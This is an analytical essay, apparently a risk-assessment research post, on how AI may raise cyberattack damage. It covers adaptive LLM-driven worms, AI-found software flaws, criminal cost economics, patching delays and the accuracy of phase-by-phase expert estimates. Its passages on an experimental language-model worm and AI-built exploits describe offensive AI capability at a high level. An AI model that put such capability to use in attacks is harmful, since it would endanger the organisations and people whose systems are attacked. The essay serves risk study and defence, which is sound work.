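The analysis so far covers what happens if attackers get elite exploits, but the list of 17 worms shows that they could once do comparable damage without them. Only four of those worms damaged data, and two of them, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, spread by email without an elite exploit. ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million machines in 2000, roughly 75 times as many as NotPetya. Email filters have since made it much harder to spread worms this way.

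Even the study's upper limit on damage, $150 billion, comes from worms that don't use what Halstead and Righetti define as elite exploits. They base the figure on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which the malware arrives in a phishing email and an employee has to download it. They acknowledge that elite exploits may not be necessary and mention three alternatives: combining many weaker exploits, relying on some action by users, and using AI to change the worm's code as it spreads. AI might make one of these possible before it can write elite exploits, but they left all three out of the model.

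Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have since built an experimental worm that adapts in this way, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It uses a language model to study each machine it reaches and choose a suitable attack. If one attack fails, it tries another. Fixing a single flaw would have stopped WannaCry from spreading, but would block only one of this worm's attacks.

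The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines of various kinds, each with common weaknesses they had planted. Over 15 seven-day runs, it gained extensive control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. (The paper puts the share it broke into at 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified.) The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws made public after its language model's training had ended.

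This is good evidence that a worm can spread inside a network without an elite exploit, but much weaker evidence that such a worm could cause $10 billion in damage. WannaCry reached 230,000 machines in seven hours, while this worm reached about 20 in a week, on a small network where every machine had a weakness. Guan and colleagues measured how far the worm spread, not how much harm it could do. They also deliberately gave it no way to hide, so the test can't show how a stealthier version would fare against a company that monitors its network.

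The experiment may also have revealed a different bottleneck, the software around the language model. The worm ran on a fairly small model that anyone can download, and Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to the software they built around it. They withheld the details. Most criminals may be unable to build such software themselves, but nobody asked the GovAI respondents how many could, or how soon AI would write it for them.

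A second route to a destructive worm changes the estimate even if it rarely works. Suppose individual professionals can't develop elite exploits today, AI raises their chance of doing so to 25%, and the rest of the work is easy. If elite exploits are the only route, their chance of building a destructive worm rises from zero to 25%. If they already have an independent 20% chance of succeeding with an adaptive worm, their total chance rises to 40%. In that second case, an assessor who looked only at exploits would put the final chance at 25% instead of 40%.

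Building a study around one bottleneck gives AI developers something definite to test. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had produced an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system with three of the four elite features. The exploit lacked the fourth because FreeBSD runs on too few machines. Halstead and Righetti concluded that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos and with no safeguards might well meet their condition.

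A model that passes such a test is alarming only if attackers can do the rest of the work. If attackers can also build destructive worms without an elite exploit, a model's failure on the test is not reassuring. An assessor could ask experts what share of the destructive worms they expect over the next few years would use an elite exploit. If the answer were 60%, a model that failed every test for elite exploits could still help attackers build the other 40%.

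## Whether an easier phase means more harm

Cost shares, success rates and missing capabilities indicate where AI could make an attack easier, but concluding that this would lead to more harm takes a further argument. Rodriguez and colleagues offer what they call the cost-collapse argument, which holds that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could drastically reduce the money, time or skill needed for phases that used to require a lot of it. They write only that cheaper attacks would "potentially" be more frequent.

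The full argument needs five premises:

1. Costly phases have kept many people from carrying out serious attacks.
2. AI makes those phases much cheaper.
3. Once they are cheaper, nothing else holds the attackers back.
4. Attackers use the saving to attack more often, or to attack better.
5. Defenders don't gain enough from AI to cancel this out.

A ransomware gang and a state planning sabotage face different obstacles, so a premise of the argument may be true of one kind of attack and false of the other.

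### Ways around the expensive phase

Most intruders seem to avoid the most demanding work. The table shows how attackers first got in, according to two annual reports. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from 2025, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers the firm's own investigations in 2025. The last two Mandiant figures come from SecurityWeek.

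| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (for Mandiant, by email only) | 16% | 6% |
| A false story, often told by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen logins | 13% | 9% |
| Access that another intruder already had | not given | 10% |

Only the first row is likely to involve months of expert research, and often it doesn't, because an attacker can use a flaw that the software's maker has already announced and fixed if a machine's owner hasn't installed the fix. Such machines are common. Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. By comparison, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available, in 2025, a normal number for recent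 years.

Ransomware gangs often don't break in themselves. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that another group had already got in in 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, twice the share of the year before. Stolen logins are also useful after entry. Passwork, which sells password software, reports that credential abuse occurred at some point in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data.

As with malware that is already on sale, a cheap substitute limits how much AI can save an attacker, but not every substitute works against every target. The saving is largest against the best-defended organisations. Suppose finding a new flaw costs $200,000, using a known one costs $5,000 and a stolen login costs $2,000 (invented numbers). If AI cuts the cost of finding a new flaw to $10,000, a gang that can use the login saves nothing. But if the target has installed every fix and its logins require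 a physical key, the gang has to find a new flaw, and AI saves it $190,000.

Defenders of the premise can fairly reply that the breach figures only cover people who attacked. Gangs buy logins partly because finding flaws is expensive, and anyone who gave up for lack of a cheap route is missing from the figures. Verizon also defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data, so an attack that only destroys things doesn't count. For destructive worms, bought logins were apparently a poor substitute for EternalBlue. Somebody is clearly paying for unknown flaws, because Kutscher estimates that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before the fix came out. But that average counts flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that one spy agency used twice can count as much as one that criminals used against thousands of firms.

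The premise therefore looks right for the most ambitious espionage and sabotage, and mostly wrong for the crimes that fill the statistics.

### What AI has made cheaper

The evidence that AI makes flaws easier to find is now very strong. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Specialists, nearly all from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as serious ones.

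Finding ten times as many flaws doesn't mean each one costs a tenth as much, because someone has to pay for the AI and check its findings. Many of the partners were also searching their own code, which an outside attacker may not have. An attacker also has to turn a flaw into an attack. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but their own errors probably interfered with the plan.

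AI may help attackers more with flaws that already have a fix (*n-days*) than with flaws that don't (*zero-days*). Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains why. Finding a zero-day means searching a whole program, while an attacker looking for an n-day can compare the versions from before and after the fix. The lines that changed tend to show where the flaw is. This comparison used to take a lot of work, and attackers now give it to AI. Making n-days easier to exploit could affect ordinary victims more than doing the same for zero-days, because ordinary criminals already use n-days.

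Attackers' requests to AI show which work they want to hand over. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About 69% had used AI to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network. This fits the Google DeepMind survey, in which weaponization was the most expensive phase.

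However, much of this help may have been worth very little. The typical piece of AI-assisted malware in Verizon's report did something that 55 known examples already did, and less than 2.5% of cases involved a technique with at most one known example. An attacker who could have copied existing malware may have saved only a few hours. Verizon took some of its AI results from the work of Guru and colleagues, so the two reports are not fully independent. Both datasets end before Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview in April 2026, so they probably understate how much AI can save an attacker now.

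### Partners, payment and patience

Even if AI makes the difficult phase of an attack easy, a ransomware gang still has to get paid, and 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data didn't pay. The median payment also fell, from $150,000 to $139,875. If a gang breaks into twice as many firms, it also has to negotiate with twice as many, and most of them will still pay nothing.

It also needs partners. Mandiant reports that some groups specialise in breaking in and others in extortion, and that they increasingly work together directly instead of trading access on underground markets. The median time between the break-in and the second group's arrival fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An established ransomware group with a good supplier may therefore have all the access it can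 use. If suppliers stop selling to strangers, newcomers are worse off, which would support the SaferAI experts who thought the hard part was getting an operator to accept you.

State espionage has other limits. The median espionage case in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for 122 days, and cases involving one hidden back door, BRICKSTORM, averaged 393 days. During that time, someone has to maintain the access, decide what to take and interpret it, and someone senior has to accept the risk of exposure. Easier entry shortens only the beginning of such an operation. It may let a unit start more operations, but then the unit needs more analysts.

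Criminals' habits also limit how much harm an easier phase causes, but less than they did in 2025, because criminals no longer have to build AI tools themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty specialists, where one participant remarked that criminals make plenty of money without AI and won't build new tools while the old ones work. That was reasonable at the time, but in November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit that attackers had already used around the world.

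The best reply to all these limits is that most of them come from work people have to do, and AI can do much of that work, such as negotiating in any language or sorting stolen documents. This is persuasive where the limit is a shortage of analysts or negotiators, but less so elsewhere. AI can't make a firm pay when it has good backups and a policy of refusing, and a minister who fears retaliation won't fear it less because the exploit was easier to develop. People also still supervise some of the work. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes attacks on an estimated 62 organisations in which humans approved what the AI did.

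### One price cut, three outcomes

How attackers respond to a lower cost depends on what was limiting them. Suppose an attack costs $20,000, criminals carry out 100 a year, and AI halves the cost to $10,000. (All the numbers here are invented.)

Perhaps there were only 100 attacks because the criminals' negotiators couldn't handle more victims. The technical staff now have spare time to help negotiate, which allows about five more attacks a year.

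Or perhaps the criminals had $2 million to spend and no more. The same money now pays for 200 attacks.

A third possibility is that only 100 firms were worth attacking. Suppose an attack on one of them brings in $30,000 on average, counting failed attacks, while an attack on any of 900 smaller firms brings in $15,000. If the cost of an attack falls from $20,000 to $10,000, attacking the smaller firms becomes profitable. The number of attacks then rises to 1,000, provided that the criminals can fund the new attacks from their earnings and find people to carry them out.

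| What limited the criminals | Attacks at $20,000 each | At $10,000 | At $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators' time | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Money | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Firms worth attacking | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last column shows what happens if AI halves the cost again. In the bottom row, the first halving multiplied attacks by ten, but the second adds none because all 1,000 firms are already victims. Someone who saw only the first halving would expect a disaster from the second, while the second on its own would suggest that cost doesn't matter.

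Real criminals have all these limits at once, and the tightest one decides:

number of attacks = smallest of (budget ÷ cost per attack, attacks the group has people for, targets worth more than the cost)

If a phase becomes cheaper, a gang that was short of money may double its attacks and then run out of negotiators. So an expert who is asked only how much cheaper the phase becomes can't say how many more attacks to expect.

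Harm also grows more slowly than the number of attacks if the new victims are smaller. In the tenfold case, the criminals' income rises from $3 million to $16.5 million, a factor of 5.5. But harm can grow faster than the number of attacks if the victims get bigger. Criminals who were short of money could keep making 100 attacks but choose bigger victims, spending the full $20,000 on each attack, which now buys what used to cost $40,000.

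### Attack counts in 2026

Google's analysts recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, so n-days, which are flaws that were already public, must have risen from roughly 2.6 to 6.6. N-days therefore account for more than half of the increase, and they are where AI should help attackers most.

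Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The timing fits, but attackers also had far more flaws to choose from, which could explain at least some of the rise in exploitation. The number of newly published flaws doubled between January and August, to 10,740 a month. The monthly exploitation counts are also small enough that a single burst of activity by one group can move them, as the Google researchers warn in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

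Attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI in the first half of 2026, according to data from the security firm VulnCheck reported in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). That rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for all flaws. The comparison tests whether published AI discoveries are unusually attractive to attackers, not whether attackers who have AI attack more. The data also cover only the first months of the big AI search programmes, which began in April and May.

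*High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 saw AI in just 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. This is probably an undercount, because investigators can examine the victim's machines but rarely the attacker's.

The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the number of attacks, since criminals can use one flaw against a single company or ten thousand. Better data on victims could help show which limit AI has loosened. If smaller firms start to make up more of the victims, attacks on them have probably become profitable. If the kinds of victims stay the same but each gang has more of them, the limit was probably money or technical labour. If gangs break into many firms and then do nothing with the access, they are short of people for the later phases.

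### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and some of them got the best tools first. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in the spring of 2026 so that the makers of important software could search their own code before attackers had anything similar. Companies that own their code can quickly fix the flaws they find. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

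Open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, have been much slower to patch. By late May they had patched 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. In November VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with only 217 marked as fixed.

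That is 0.6%, but the percentage is misleading because volunteers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. As of May, Anthropic had reported fewer than one in ten of the open-source flaws that its model rated serious. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the record covers only open-source projects, so it omits fixes that companies like Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Anthropic also says it may miss fixes that developers make without announcing them. Still, VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes since September against almost 12,000 new findings, and incomplete records seem unlikely to explain all of that gap.

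Checking AI-generated bug reports takes much of the effort. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, now gets about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). *Security Stagflation* (Center for Internet Security) argues that the human capacity to sort such reports can't grow to match. That is too pessimistic if AI can do much of the sorting, although a developer still has to decide whether a repair will break something else.

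Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. These duplicates waste time, but they also mean that attackers with similar tools will probably find the same flaws. That helps defenders, because each repair is then more likely to remove a flaw that attackers would have used.

### From a fix to an installed fix

A fix protects only the machines it is installed on, so every flaw that defenders find with AI adds to the work of installing fixes. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes an estimate by IBM and Red Hat that a hypothetical flaw in a common Java component could affect about 285,000 business applications. Repairing them separately could take 20 hours each, or 5.7 million hours in total. Someone has to find out which systems use the component, test the new version and install it.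 Verizon reports that the median time to deal fully with a critical flaw rose from 32 days to 43, while the typical organisation had 50% more such flaws to handle.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. After a research company's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

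We can put the race between patching and exploitation into a simple formula:

days exposed = days until the fix is installed − days until attackers can exploit the flaw

If the firm takes 43 days to install the fix and the attackers take 4 to produce an exploit, the firm is exposed for 39 days. If the attackers had needed 20 days, the exposure would have been 23 days. The attackers' speed therefore matters a great deal, but they have little room left to get faster, since even an exploit on the first day would add only four days of exposure. Defenders have much more room to improve, if they can find the staff and tolerate the risk of faulty updates. A firm that installed the fix in ten days would cut its exposure from 39 days to six.

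Anthropic expects AI to make important software much safer eventually, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they fix them. This is plausible because a properly installed fix stops every attacker from using the flaw, and developers can search new code before they release it. The arguments against it are mostly about incentives. As participants at a Federation of American Scientists meeting noted, a firm pays the whole cost of its own security while much of the benefit goes to others. They also blamed slow adoption of defensive AI on compliance rules, the cost of fitting new tools into old systems, and staff who already get too many alerts.

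Even if defenders patched software very well, attackers could still get in by deceiving people. Several participants expected attackers to make this switch as defenders fixed software flaws too quickly for them to keep up. Voice phishing is already the second most common way attackers get in among Mandiant's cases. In the simulated attacks that Verizon studied, people fell for lures by phone or text message 40% more often than for lures by email. An assessor who asks experts how AI changes the exploitation of software flaws should therefore also ask how many of the attackers who fail at it would switch to deceiving people by phone.

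## Phase-by-phase questions against a direct estimate

SaferAI's nine experts each had to supply about 400 numbers over eight weeks. A direct question, such as how much damage this kind of ransomware attack will cause next year, would have taken them minutes. The longer procedure is worth the effort only if it gives a better answer. That could mean the estimate is closer to the truth, the experts agree more, or outsiders can more easily check the reasoning or see which part of an attack the added risk comes from. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, showing every number behind an estimate makes it easier to check, even if the numbers are wrong.

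Breaking a question into parts makes the reasoning easier to check. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether it also makes the answer more accurate, and their results conflict.

### Experiments with almanac questions

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 business students questions with known answers, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The rest answered smaller questions, including what percentage of Americans smoked cigarettes and how many they smoked a day, and the researchers combined the answers. They scored each estimate by its error factor, so an estimate five times too high or too low scored 5 and a perfect one scored 1.

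The students were in three groups, which gave 13 comparisons between the two methods. The breakdown was significantly more accurate in nine and slightly less accurate in one. For tobacco, the median error factor fell from 103 to 2.1 in one group but only from 9.0 to 5.7 in another, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Across all the groups, though, 64% of the direct answers about tobacco were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the combined ones. The breakdown helped very little with the number of American families, which the students already knew roughly.

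The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent in for a radio station's contest. The right answer was 66.5 million. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) admit that the 1975 paper misprinted it as 66.5 billion and that other researchers repeated the figure without questioning it. In one group, breaking the question down cut the median error factor from 831 to 148, a huge improvement that still left the estimate useless. The main reason to expect a breakdown to help with numbers this large is that most people have no feel for them.

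In 1988, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found that breaking questions down made estimates more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong's reanalysis of their data showed that the benefit depended on the question. For six questions with very large answers that people disagreed about, breaking the question down cut the typical error factor from 99 to 3. For five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, it raised the error factor from 1.8 to 2.3.

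They then ran an experiment of their own with 280 people and ten questions. These are six of the results:

| Question (for the US unless stated) | Error factor, direct | Error factor, broken down |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
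| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The breakdown improved estimates on five of the six questions whose answers ran into the millions. It made estimates worse on three of the four questions with small answers, although the differences on the questions about presidents and bank failures could easily be due to chance.

When people broke down the question about Argentine immigrants, their estimates of each part varied as much as their direct estimates, and the errors compounded instead of cancelling out. A breakdown helps only if people know more about the parts than about the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend a trial with about 20 people, and asking the direct question if the participants' direct answers vary less than their answers to the parts or the combined result.

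People who used the breakdown were also a little less overconfident, though they didn't get more answers within 10% of the truth. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be that close, and 11% were. Those who used the breakdown expected 33%, and 9% were.

### Averages and products

"Breaking a question down" covers different calculations. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, asked graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions in two experiments. Instead of judging the chance of an event A directly, the students judged it twice, once assuming that a related event B was true and once assuming that it wasn't. They also judged the chance of B. The rule for combining the answers is:

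*P*(A) = *P*(A, given B) × *P*(B) + *P*(A, given not B) × *P*(not B)

In an attack, for example, A could be that a gang gets into a firm, and B that the firm has left a known flaw unfixed. If 40% of firms have left the flaw unfixed, and the gang gets into 50% of those and 10% of the others, its overall chance of getting into a randomly chosen firm is 26%.

The combined judgments were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students answered the same questions again. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic, which reduces random errors and makes answers less extreme. That makes sense because the result is a weighted average, which in the example has to lie between 10% and 50%.

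In an attack chain, by contrast, a gang that fails at one phase has no chance at the next, so the second half of the formula is zero and only a product remains. The product of nine chances is normally lower than any of them, so the answer becomes more extreme with every phase. This experiment is good evidence for asking about patched and unpatched firms separately, but much weaker evidence for multiplying phases.

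Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) report the clearest negative result in *Divide and conquer*. Like SaferAI, they asked for a range as well as a best guess. Some people estimated almanac quantities directly, some used a breakdown that the researchers supplied, and some made their own. Neither kind of breakdown significantly improved the best guesses or the calibration of the ranges (how often the truth fell inside them). The breakdowns only changed the direction of the errors, so that people tended to guess too high instead of too low.

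MacGregor and Armstrong report that participants in that experiment did say the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. An expert's feeling that a narrow question is easier is therefore poor evidence that the final estimate will be better.

Reminding people of the parts may not help either. Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984), in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, tested college students on problems in which people tend to ignore how common something is to begin with. Students who listed the relevant factors did no better than those without help. A step-by-step procedure helped with one of the two problems. A tutorial worked best, but only 42% of answers to the first problem and 31% to the second were within ten percentage points of the correct answer. Giving experts a list of attack phases and then asking for an overall judgment is therefore probably not enough.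 Someone also has to specify how the phases combine, and a computer should do the calculations, because the students made many arithmetic mistakes.

Most of these experiments tested students on questions outside their field. Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease is an exception because its judges were pathologists. A formula that combined their ratings of separate features of tissue samples predicted patients' survival better than their overall ratings did. But Einhorn could fit the formula to how long the patients had lived, and nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks.

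### Which parts of an attack to split

These results suggest splitting some parts of a cyber risk model and not others. The annual damage in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, $104 million without AI, is a large quantity that nobody has measured. Breakdowns did well on questions much like this one, so it makes sense to ask separately about the number of gangs, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per success.

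SaferAI's 6.4% chance of success means that about 6 attempts in 100 succeed, which someone who investigates break-ins can easily imagine, so splitting it into nine phases might make the estimate worse. The case for splitting is stronger for extremely rare events, because tiny numbers are as hard to judge as huge ones. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of an American's chance of dying of botulism in a year, 1 in 100 million. Phases may therefore help more with estimating the chance of a catastrophic attack on a power grid than with ordinary ransomware.

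The experiments mostly tested one person's unaided guesses, so they may understate how much a breakdown helps a team. An assessor can replace some guesses with data, such as the average ransom in police records. Different people can also answer different parts. A specialist in Windows networks can estimate lateral movement and a ransom negotiator can estimate how many victims pay, while few people know both well enough to judge the whole.

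### What the list leaves out

A breakdown can also mislead people by looking complete. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw it assigned about 8% of failures to that last branch.

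Other people saw a version without the branches for starting, ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47% but rose to only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

The finding applies to lists of attack phases. If a list includes a line for "any other way in" to cover unfamiliar methods, experts will probably give that line too little weight. Asking them to write down their own attack routes before they see the official list would be a better precaution. The assessor could also show two groups different lists and compare the totals. If the totals differ a lot, the choice of list is affecting the result.

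An expert who answers the direct question can't be misled by a list, but can still forget things, and nobody can see what they forgot. With a published list, a reader can at least notice that insiders, for example, are missing.

### More branches, different totals

The length of the list also affects the result. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Let *s*(A) be the support, or strength of evidence, that comes to mind for a description A. The judged chance that A is true rather than B is:

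judged chance of A = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

A more detailed description brings more to mind, so *s* grows when someone spells out what A includes. In one of their studies, people estimated on average that 58% of deaths in the US come from natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%, although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

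This tendency can push a cyber estimate either way. If an assessor replaces "the gang gets in" with a list of software flaws, phishing emails and stolen logins, experts will tend to judge success more likely. But dividing an attack into phases also spells out ways it can fail, such as the gang not getting in, not gaining administrator rights or not spreading. Listing nine such failures should make success seem less likely. The questionnaire's designer can therefore unintentionally raise or lower the overall estimate by choosing what to split.

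Multiplying estimates compounds their errors. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that two estimates that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. If an expert judges ten phases and puts each 10% too low, the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the true figure. SaferAI's nine estimates for the ransomware gang give a 6.4% chance of success. If each were 10% too low, the true chance would be about 16.5%.

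Independent errors do less damage. If each of the ten estimates were equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, the errors would mostly cancel, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4 instead of almost 3. But an expert who underrates hackers will probably underrate them at every phase. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review by MacGregor, warns that when the estimates are multiplied together, the result is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

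This problem is less serious for uplift than for the absolute level of risk. Suppose an expert puts every phase 10% too low both with and without AI. Both products are then too low by the same factor, which disappears when the assessor divides one by the other. An estimate that AI doubles the gang's chance of success can therefore be right even though both chances are wrong. The errors don't cancel if the expert misjudges how much AI helps, which is quite likely because experts have much less experience of AI-assisted attacks than of ordinary ones.

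Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, named a related mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Almost anything looks improbable if a person splits it into enough required stages and gives each a moderate chance. Yudkowsky's example is an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

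Yudkowsky blames three habits. People hesitate to give any stage a chance close to 100%. They don't raise the chances of later stages enough to account for success in the earlier ones, even though a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than anyone thought at the start. They also forget that there may be other ways to reach the same end.

SaferAI's method guards against the first two of these. It sets some phases at 100% and asks experts for the chance of passing each phase, assuming the gang has passed the one before. But experts can still adjust too little for that assumption. A quick check is to ask them what share of all attempts succeed and compare their answer with the product of their phase estimates. The fallacy doesn't make every low product wrong, since some attacks need so much to go right that they really are unlikely.

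### Structured techniques in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies face a similar choice, and some have tested their methods on working analysts. In a popular technique called the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists the possible explanations along one side of a table and the evidence along the other, then looks for evidence against each explanation.

In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave a probability problem to analysts who had recently trained in the technique and to colleagues who hadn't. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In both groups, the total probability changed with how finely the question divided the possibilities, as support theory predicts.

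The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged the results across analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%. This was one artificial task, and the technique isn't a breakdown into phases. Still, the result suggests that an assessor may gain more from correcting and averaging experts' answers than from changing how the experts think.

The techniques may be more useful for widening the range of possibilities that analysts consider. Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce reviewed a small sample of American intelligence reports for RAND in 2016. The reports that used structured techniques generally covered more possible outcomes and implications than the others. The techniques may not have caused this, because analysts may choose them for questions where they already see many possible outcomes.

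### Roger and Kryś on SaferAI's models

In 2026 Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, challenged SaferAI's approach in an online discussion, and Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied. Roger would instead show experts the new AI model, tell them everything known about its capabilities, and ask for the median annual damage they expect. He expects their answer to be more accurate than a figure reached by multiplying narrow estimates together.

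His main reason is that a fixed formula leaves out considerations that could change the total severalfold, and refining the estimate for one phase matters very little by comparison. If attacks become very profitable, many more people may attempt them. If firms lose a lot of money, they will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. AI may also enable a kind of attack that nobody has listed. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for all of this.

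Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that a direct question relies more on each expert's mental picture. Experts interpret even narrow questions differently, and with a broad one they could be imagining entirely different attacks without knowing it. Kryś conceded that the gain from narrow questions might be lost when the answers are combined, and that SaferAI's formula doesn't handle attackers' and defenders' reactions well. But he wasn't confident that experts would handle those reactions any better in their heads.

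The evidence for Kryś's claim about ease is weak, because participants in Henrion and colleagues' experiment also found the parts easier but were no more accurate. Kryś cited three older studies as support, but noted that they might not apply to SaferAI's kind of model. One was the experiment by Kleinmuntz and colleagues, whose method averages chances instead of multiplying them. Roger's claim also lacks a direct test. Including more considerations improves an estimate only if the expert gives them roughly the right weight.

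Kryś had also argued that consensus is much easier to reach on narrow questions. Roger called this a bad reason to prefer them, because if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about how the answers combine, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

Two experts can agree about every attack phase and still give damage estimates that differ sixfold. Suppose both think AI would double the ransomware gangs' chance of success, from 6.4% to 12.8%. SaferAI's formula then doubles the annual damage from $104 million to $208 million. But the first expert thinks the higher profits will triple the number of attacks, which would raise the damage to $624 million. The second thinks firms will improve their defences until the chance of success is back to 6.4%, which would bring the damage back to $104 million.

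SaferAI would capture part of this difference because it also asks how many gangs there are and how many attacks they attempt. Experts in its cyber study disagreed most about these numbers. But SaferAI would miss the second expert's point because its model holds defences constant. So Roger is right that agreement about phases isn't evidence that the total is sound. Kryś fairly answers part of the criticism by pointing out that experts who give different totals may be picturing different scenarios. Narrow questions make that less likely, so the remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the facts.

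Kryś's strongest argument is that a breakdown shows where the risk comes from. Suppose AI raises the chance of passing one phase from 50% to 70% (a factor of 1.4) and another from 40% to 50% (a factor of 1.25). Attacks then succeed 1.75 times as often. On a logarithmic scale, the first phase accounts for 60% of the increase and the second for 40%. In a similar calculation, SaferAI attributed most of the rise in the gang's chance of success with late-2025 AI to gaining administrator rights, and very little to moving through the network. With AI that solved every benchmark task, the contributions were more even. A defender could use such a breakdown, but not a single figure for total damage, to decide what to protect first.

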